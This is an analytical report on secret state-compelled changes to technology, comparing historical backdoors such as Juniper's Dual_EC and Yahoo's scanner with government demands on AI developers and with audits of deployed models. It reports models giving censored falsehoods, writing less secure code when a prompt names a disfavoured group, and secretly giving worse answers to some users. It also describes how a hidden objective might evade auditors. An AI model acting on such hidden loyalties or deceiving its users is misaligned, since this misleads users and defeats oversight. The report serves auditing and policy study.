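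The group compromised hundreds of companies and sought phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile caught the intrusion early, and its security chief and three colleagues cut a cable in a data centre to end it.

It is less clear how much the wiretap systems contributed. The privacy group EPIC (2025) says the hackers succeeded by exploiting the access that CALEA required. The first reports were more cautious, and the security expert Schneier, in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, thought their wording pointed to an intermediary between the government and the carriers. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* lists lawful intercept systems among those breached, but the hackers also took a lot of data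 from elsewhere in the networks. The hackers therefore reached the mandated systems but did not necessarily get in through them.

Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that the US cyber agency had warned the government four years earlier that weak security in the phone networks had created a "perilous" situation. The warning was in a report that the government withheld.

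### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration openly asked manufacturers to put an NSA-designed encryption chip, called Clipper, into telecommunications equipment. Each device would send a copy of its encryption key that only the government could unlock. The NSA uses the term "nobody but us" for this kind of arrangement, in which a system is secure against everyone except the agency.

Because the proposal was public, researchers could attack it before many people relied on it. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could forge the attached data, which only a 16-bit checksum protected, and so use the strong encryption without giving the government a usable key. By 1996 the plan was effectively dead, according to the National Law Review. Companies and civil liberties groups had also campaigned against it, using the same security argument that Apple now makes against Britain's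 notice.

### How the changes came out

| Case | Lever | What changed | How long it stayed hidden | How it came out | Who else used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Secret ownership | Weakened ciphers | Over 20 years until the first press reports, 50 until the full story | Press reports, then a leaked CIA history | Possibly three or four other countries |
| Dual_EC and Juniper | NSA role in a standard; reportedly, Pentagon contracts | A generator that could have a secret key | Weakness: about a year. Juniper intruder's change: over three years | Academic analysis and Snowden's documents; Juniper's code review | An intruder, reportedly Chinese |
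| Athens | Hijacked wiretap software; alleged secret consent | Hidden code on phone switches | About seven months, and another 11 from the public | Failed text messages | The unidentified tappers |
| TOM-Skype | Chinese rules on content; no specific order known | Chat program that uploaded messages | At least a year | Outside researcher | Strangers had got into the servers |
| Yahoo | Secret US order or directive | Scanner for all incoming email | Weeks from its security team, about 17 months from the public | Former employees | Nobody known |
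| Salt Typhoon | Public 1994 law | Wiretap systems at carriers | The systems were public; the break-in lasted months or longer | Investigations and press reports | Chinese state hackers |

Outsiders found the weakness in two of the six cases. Shumow and Ferguson needed only a published standard, and Villeneuve examined a program that anyone could download. In Athens and at Juniper, the company or its supplier found the unauthorised code. Researchers later explained what the code at Juniper did and discovered that the older design was also unsafe.

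Leaks exposed Crypto AG and Yahoo's scanner, and provided the best evidence that the NSA had planned Dual_EC's weakness. Yahoo is the only case in which a company is known to have kept quiet under a legal duty, and its scanner became public only because former employees revealed it.

Third parties clearly took over or broke into a means of access in the Juniper, Athens and Salt Typhoon cases. The TOM-Skype case is more doubtful, because Villeneuve found signs that intruders had used the servers to share pirated films but no evidence that they had read the messages. At Yahoo there was a flaw but no known break-in.

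All six cases became public, so they cannot show how many secret changes remain undisclosed. They probably overstate how often outsiders exploit such changes, since exploitation is one way a change gets noticed. The Athens taps, for example, might have stayed hidden if the intruders had not tried to improve them. The cases probably also understate how long changes last, because the best-hidden ones are missing. Outsiders exploited three of the six openings, which shows that the danger is real but not that a secret change has a 50% chance of being hijacked.

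### The case for secret access

Crypto AG was a great success for the agencies involved. In the 1980s its machines supplied roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed, and the United States used them to monitor Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis that began in 1979. Dobson and colleagues rank the operation among the largest, longest and most successful of its kind in the Cold War. There is no public evidence that a hostile state ever exploited the weakness. A government could reasonably conclude that a well-guarded secret change can be worth the risk.

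Lawful wiretapping has a fairly good record too. American judges alone authorise a couple of thousand wiretaps in a typical year, and few cases like Athens or Salt Typhoon have become public in three decades. But an abuse as well hidden as the one in Athens would not appear in that record until something went wrong.

Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, offered a separate defence of Yahoo's scanner in Fortune (2016). He argued that a computer scan of messages, like an email provider's virus check, should not count as a search that needs a warrant. By this reasoning, most users lost little privacy if the scanner picked out only messages with one terrorist group's signature. This does not address Stamos's complaint that the program itself was insecure.

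These arguments compare the benefits to a state with the risks it can see. Much of the harm falls on customers and on companies, some of which lost foreign business after Snowden's disclosures. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) reports two security researchers' reactions to the Athens case. Blaze saw it as evidence that wiretap systems become attractive targets. Steven Bellovin agreed but put more emphasis on good logs and procedures, which Vodafone lacked. Defenders of lawful access can reasonably cite Bellovin's point for systems that auditors know about, but it helps them much less when a company has to hide a change from its own security staff.

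### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison works best for secret logging. A chatbot company that copied conversations for a ministry would create a store of sensitive text, as TOM Online and Yahoo did, and would have the same reasons to build it quickly and tell few people. Crandall and colleagues note that testing usually cannot detect surveillance, because messages go through whether or not anyone records them. Villeneuve pasted politically sensitive words from the logs into TOM-Skype and could not trigger an upload. He learned what the program did from badly protected servers, which a more careful company would have secured.

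The comparison is weaker for an aim trained into a model. Engineers can check a cipher against a specification that states exactly what it should compute, and Dual_EC's published design was enough to reveal the danger. A language model has no such specification. Its developer may publish a description of how it should behave, but nobody can work out from that what its weights should be. An auditor who compares two versions of a model can see that the weights differ without knowing what the difference does.

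The checks on Juniper's software failed even with a specification. An accredited laboratory certified it without noticing that the second generator never ran. Nobody could tell the output of the intruder's version apart from the original's. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the built-in self-test so that the altered generator would pass. A developer under a secret order could do something similar by choosing the tests for its own altered model.

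The older products also could not choose whom to mislead or how, as an AI model could. A weakened cipher, for example, exposes whatever people send through it. None of the six changes was designed to persuade anyone. The closest was TOM-Skype's blocking of messages, which its users knew about. These cases are therefore poor evidence on whether a state could make a hidden objective work in an AI model, or on how much harm it would do.

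A model's use of judgment could also make a secret change easier to detect. Syria's diplomats could not tell from an encoded message that the cipher was weak, but a chatbot's users can read its answers and compare them with each other or with a rival chatbot's. A model that uses judgment may also fail in ways its makers did not plan, much as the Athens intruders' update disrupted text messaging. Users would have less evidence to compare if the model acted on its hidden objective only rarely or gave each user a different plausible answer.

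The Juniper case suggests another risk, that an intruder could take over a hidden objective someone else put in a model. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding a means of access to a program usually takes extensive changes, which someone may notice, while hijacking an existing one can take very few. Juniper's intruder mainly had to replace one number. If a developer had already trained a model to look for ways to serve one government, an intruder might need much less work to make it serve another, though this is speculation because it is not known how easily a trained-in loyalty can be redirected. A narrow backdoor would be simpler to abuse, because an outsider would only have to learn the trigger.

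Evidence of a secret change is harder to preserve when a company hosts its own AI model. Checkoway and colleagues could reconstruct what happened at Juniper because they had copies of its software going back nearly a decade. The researchers who studied TOM-Skype could take the program apart and download its keyword lists every day. People can also keep copies of an open-weight model. But a company that hosts its own model can change it and restore the old version a few days later, and its users will have only their saved conversations to study.

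Yahoo's scanner is the closest precedent for a hosted chatbot, since it ran on the company's own servers and only insiders discovered it. The security team found it, then stopped investigating because the chief executive had approved it. An AI company's security team might well do the same, and the public would then depend on someone leaving and talking to a reporter.

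## Government demands on AI developers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, governments asked AI companies to hand over users' data, change their products and terms, give access to models before release, and withdraw models already on sale. No publicly known demand combined legal compulsion, secrecy and a change to how a model behaves. The closest case was a dispute in June 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was largely public. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which announced its disputes and took one of them to court, whereas a company that complied quietly would leave far less of a record.

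### Users' conversations

In a child abuse investigation that became public in October 2025, US investigators used a warrant to ask OpenAI who had typed certain prompts into ChatGPT. Police usually ask a company about someone they already suspect, but this request was based on prompts the suspect had shared with an undercover officer in an anonymous chat. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) considers the request appropriately narrow and says it helped solve the case. Press reports said investigators had already identified him from other things he told the officer, so the warrant may have added little.

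This kind of request is called a reverse search, and it could be put to much worse uses. The interior ministry from the first section could ask a chatbot company for a list of everyone who had typed the protest movement's name. If the company had kept the chats, the ministry would get the list without any change to the product.

Abdalla was reporting on a meeting held by the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. One speaker, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that AI agents may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords. Governments can obtain that material only if the company keeps it and can link it to a user. Companies keep data partly for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company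 keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The police can therefore also request up to 30 days of conversations.

A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and thought the chats might contain evidence. The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI objected and lost, and the requirement to keep new chats lasted until late September.

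This court order is the closest public example of compelled logging at an AI company. It affected hundreds of millions of people without changing anything they saw on their screens. The order was on the public court record from the start, but OpenAI did not explain it to users until early June. The comparison with a secret state order is limited because private companies had asked for the data, and OpenAI stored it separately instead of passing it to a government.

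Companies also publish counts of government requests. OpenAI reported 71 requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. The numbers have presumably grown with ChatGPT since. These counts are poor evidence about secret orders, because US law lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges, and a count does not show whether any request required new logging.

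### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used special versions of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms let the military use them for work such as offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

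In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Defense secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

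Hegseth demanded a contract change that Anthropic could have accepted without modifying the model, although the department might later have wanted retraining if Claude refused a lawful task. An agency can sometimes get a model's behaviour changed just by asking. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

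Anthropic turned Hegseth down on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeal ruling, Michael cited the company's refusal and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the questions as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic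 suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly train Claude to fail at military tasks the company disliked, which would be close to a hidden objective, but one that served the developer. The evidence for this was thin. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it no longer relied on its earlier claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed systems.

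### Two courts, two labels

Hegseth had labelled the company under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court. On 27 August the district court in California struck down the label under the older law. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that officials kept negotiating with it afterwards.

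On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label, which rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that a company's motives don't matter under the 2018 law. It gave little weight to Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch, because Anthropic trains each new version and the military cannot keep using old ones. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

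Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", and she read it as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the second label remains in force in the meantime. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear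 the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive.

If the ruling survives, the defense secretary will have a credible legal threat against any AI company that depends on military contracts. He could use it to pressure a company into changing a model without ordering the change. The law did not stop Anthropic from talking about the dispute publicly, but a company that wanted to keep its contracts might prefer to give in privately.

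### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

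The letter did not include the government's evidence, and the department did not publish its legal basis at the time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, concluded that the letter was most likely an "is informed" letter under the export rules. The department uses such letters to notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item, and they take effect without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later discussed the letter as an "is informed" letter before a House committee, S&P Global (2026) reported. Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

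Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but saw problems with how far the order went:

- The rules most clearly cover a model's weights, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights.
- They might cover dangerous answers, such as working attack code, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items.
- They have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough.

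*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the same difficulty, because the use of a capability crosses the border while the technology itself does not. The controls ended before any court had ruled on the point.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported the finding to officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own assessment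 of the risks, not on a phone call.

Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The digital rights group EFF objected that the government had left models with similar abilities uncontrolled. The group left open whether officials wanted to punish the company or had made a bad security decision.

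### The new classifier and the conditions

On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that filters out dangerous requests and answers.

Anthropic says it trained the classifier while "working closely with the government", and that the classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had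 worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

It is less certain that the classifier was a formal condition. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the 30 June letter bases the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of the two models. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks those promises or circumstances change. It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But if Sacks is right that officials had wanted a fix from the start, they would probably not have lifted the controls without one.

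Other governments have also used blocks and bans openly. Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. A year later, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real people. Within days, xAI's sister company X announced new limits on the image tool.

### Early access under an unpublished framework

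On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release. Under the order, officials would use benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that the public may never see the benchmarks because they will be classified. The order says the scheme is voluntary and rules out any licensing requirement.

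The export controls made refusal look risky. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Spencer Fane points out that breaking export rules carries criminal penalties and calls the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, cooperated with early government reviews. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). It also said that the reviews of its model were not sustainable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*,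 2026).

Officials had until 1 August to draw up the framework, but no version was public by that date. On 3 August five senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict a model and how a company could challenge a decision. In mid-October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

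There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmarks, since they may describe in detail how to judge whether a model is useful for cyberattacks. The case is weaker for classifying the procedures, such as which companies take part and what officials may ask them to change. A review could easily end with a request for a stricter filter or for retraining. Spencer Fane notes that neither the executive order nor the agreement with Anthropic requires companies to notify customers. No public evidence suggests that a review has led to a hidden change, but if one did, customers would depend on the developer to tell them.

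### How close any demand came

| Event | Compelled? | Hidden? | Did it alter the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant for a ChatGPT user | Yes | From the suspect at first | No |
| Order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats | Yes, at private companies' request | No | No, only data storage |
| Pentagon's "all lawful uses" demand | Threatened | No | No, Anthropic refused |
| Supply chain risk labels | Yes, as a penalty for refusing | No | No |
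| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | No, though officials gave few details | No, it took them offline |
| Fable 5's new classifier | In effect, while the controls were in force | No | It changed the product's answers; no change to the weights is known |
| Limits on Grok's image tool | In part, after blocks in two countries | No | Yes, it restricted the tool |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No, a request | No | No |
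| US pre-release framework | Officially voluntary | The text is | Not known |

None of these events meets all three conditions, and no other publicly known case appears to either. The Fable 5 classifier came closest, because the company changed what its product would answer while a government order kept the product off the market. However, the change was public and had a narrow purpose that most users would probably accept. It was also a filter around the model, not an aim trained into it.

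Fable 5 had another restriction, but this one was Anthropic's own choice. At launch, the product deliberately gave worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced language models, without telling them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that a model that secretly becomes less capable for some users is misaligned. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how Anthropic responded to the backlash by openly switching such users to Opus 4.8. A company can therefore put a hidden restriction into a major commercial model, and a government could ask it to do so.

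The export control letter went privately and only to Anthropic, and the public learned of it within hours because the company announced it. Even without the announcement, customers would have noticed that two models were no longer available. If officials had asked for the same classifier during a private review before launch, customers would have had no shutdown to notice and no earlier public version to compare with the new one.

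## What tests of deployed models have found

Outsiders have often tested commercial models for political slant, mostly by asking questions and grading the answers. They have found that some widely used models make false statements that suit a government, but the tests provide much less evidence of why the models do this.

### Falsehoods in Chinese open-weight models

The most detailed evidence comes from China, where published rules on chatbot answers push developers to train models to avoid or slant certain subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese open-weight models to study how to get truthful answers from models that have learned to withhold them. Researchers usually train their own models to lie for such studies, but those may be easier to catch than models a company would release.

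The researchers chose 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned Falun Gong movement and Xinjiang. An AI model wrote 960 questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To compile a list of correct facts, they had an American model, GPT-4.1 mini, answer each question 20 times. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model.

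Each Chinese model then answered every question ten times. A grading model gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded which of the facts the answer contradicted.

| Model | Usual honesty score | Best score | Method that achieved it | Answers with a falsehood, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 66.1 | Truthful examples | 36.6%, 20.7% |
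| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 40.2 | Honesty training | 45.4%, 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 82.6 | Text completion | 37.6%, 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 | Text completion | 43.8%, 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | – | – | 3.9% |

For the *truthful examples*, the researchers put 16 unrelated questions with correct answers into the conversation before the real question. For *honesty training*, they retrained the model on general examples of honest behaviour that had nothing to do with China. For *text completion*, they dropped the chat format and gave the model a document to continue, in which a "Chinese AI" had dodged the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it. Telling the model never to lie helped much less.

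None of these methods gave the models any information about the sensitive subjects, so the weights must already have contained the correct facts. The Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues tested contained information about Tiananmen Square but had learned not to share it, whereas CBS News' summary of *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

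The models could also identify many of their own false answers. The researchers measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers a model marked false and the share of true answers it marked true. When they showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it scored 86.3%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 91.8%. Asking a model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 34.4% on this test, which is worse than guessing.

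No method removed all the falsehoods. Getting the model to write the user's next message had worked in audits of deliberately planted secrets, but it lowered the honesty scores here. The methods that worked may have succeeded partly because the censorship was shallow. Qwen3-32B became more truthful even when the examples in its context were random chats, and fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped. A developer that expected auditors to try these methods could presumably train against them.

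The scores do not measure how honest these models are in general, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong. They also knew which subjects to ask about, which an auditor looking for the effects of a secret order would not. An auditor who asked 90 questions about the wrong subjects would find nothing.

### Political answers in different countries and languages

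A peer-reviewed paper, Pan and Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), compared Chinese models with foreign ones on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The think tank CEIAS puts the refusal rates at 30 to 60% for the Chinese models and 0 to 3% for the Western ones. The gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or a different market cannot fully explain them.

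Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and newer Chinese models seem to behave differently. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to models from several countries for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead. The Chinese testing standard would encourage roughly this behavior, since it limits how many questions about politics and history a model may refuse.

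In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha also found that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17 to 41% of the time when tested on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). But Chinese models' answers vary widely. When Ozerov asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and listed the evidence.

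In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reported that three DeepSeek models had repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives in its tests as American models had. One of them, DeepSeek V3.1, did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

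That December, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem. It was barely censored in Spanish or Arabic.

More recently, CAISI (2026) measured the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered security and safeguards. A joint report with the British government's AI institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking. None of the three tested political answers, so CAISI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking are a poor guide to the Chinese models companies are choosing now.

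CAISI is also not neutral. When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But Ozerov, working separately, found the same difference between Chinese and English, which makes CAISI's finding easier to trust.

American models show a milder version of the difference. Osmonbekov (2026), in a Fortune article on Chinese censorship and AI, describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is subject to China's content rules, so a more likely cause is that much of the Chinese text their models train on comes from media that the state controls or censors.

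Ozerov also added a line to the system prompt saying that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. He tested several models this way, including ones from OpenAI and xAI, and some answered more favourably to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Running Chinese models as coding agents typically reduced their slant. Forcing models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially. Ozerov separately noticed that models given this format were much more likely to reason about which answer was expected.

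Political slant can appear in work that has nothing to do with politics, where reviewers checking for bias are unlikely to look. Ozerov found that models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China in some routine tasks.

### Less secure code for disfavoured groups

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure programs when its instructions mentioned subjects such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, even though these had no bearing on the programming task. This effect would be much more serious than slanted answers if it were deliberate. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, including Chinese state hackers, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

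CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran every combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model. An AI judge rated the security of each program. A CrowdStrike analyst checked 85 of the programs and found that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike used DeepSeek's published weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the results.

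DeepSeek-R1's programs had serious flaws 19% of the time when the request didn't describe the customer. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western model in the same test. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

The effect is less certain than the headline suggests. Each description produced 250 programs, so the Tibet result represents 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the programs are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a rise that large in one or two of the 120 comparisons. But chance would not make the worst results cluster around subjects that the Chinese government dislikes, and CrowdStrike says several of these subjects had statistically significant effects.

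Some of the rise may come from the type of program. In September 2025, The Washington Post reported early results with a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control programs in general. If the final data were similar, nearly half the increase was unrelated to Tibet. The newspaper also reported a rate of 42.1% when the customer was Islamic State, which suggests that the model may write worse code for any customer for which it has learned negative associations.

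CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests *emergent misalignment* as an explanation, in which training a model on a narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes how it behaves elsewhere. A model that has learned to treat Falun Gong as bad might produce worse results whenever the name appears, even if nobody intended it.

A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, complicates this explanation. CrowdStrike found that its code often showed even stronger effects than R1's, but Casademunt and colleagues decided against studying it because it told significantly fewer falsehoods than R1. If censorship training caused the bad code, one would expect the two problems to weaken together.

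DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of these cases, the reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to help anyway and a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was a one-line refusal. This is good evidence that the refusal comes from training rather than a filter. A programmer can at least see a refusal, but may not learn of a flaw in the code until an intruder has found it.

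### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

A commercial model can defer to one person without telling its users, apparently even when nobody planned it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The description fits Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

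Users noticed the behaviour within days. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The record of its work showed that it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying "Israel". The system prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides on controversial subjects, but no instruction to search for Musk's posts.

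xAI gave its explanation on 15 July. When someone asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it also knew that it was Grok 4 and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said and tried to match that. xAI changed the system prompt to tell the model not to rely on their stated beliefs, and published the new text.

No government was involved, and nothing public contradicts xAI's account. If that account is right, Grok 4 used a few facts about itself to infer whose views to follow. A company that wanted its model to favour a particular state might therefore not need to write that aim down anywhere.

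Users discovered that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions because xAI let them see its searches. If the model had learned those opinions during training, it would not have needed to search for them, and users would have seen only the answer.

### Checking a hosted model against a reference copy

A company that hosts its own model can replace it overnight. But a tester with a trusted copy of the model the company claims to be running has a good statistical way to check that claim.

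*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a hosted service runs the same model as a trusted copy. Because a model's answers vary at random, one different answer proves nothing. The tester therefore sends the same prompts to both many times and works out whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

This takes a measure of similarity, k, between two answers to the same prompt. A simple one counts the positions at which the two texts have the same character. If p and p′ are separate answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are separate answers from the hosted service, and E means an average, the difference between the two sources is:

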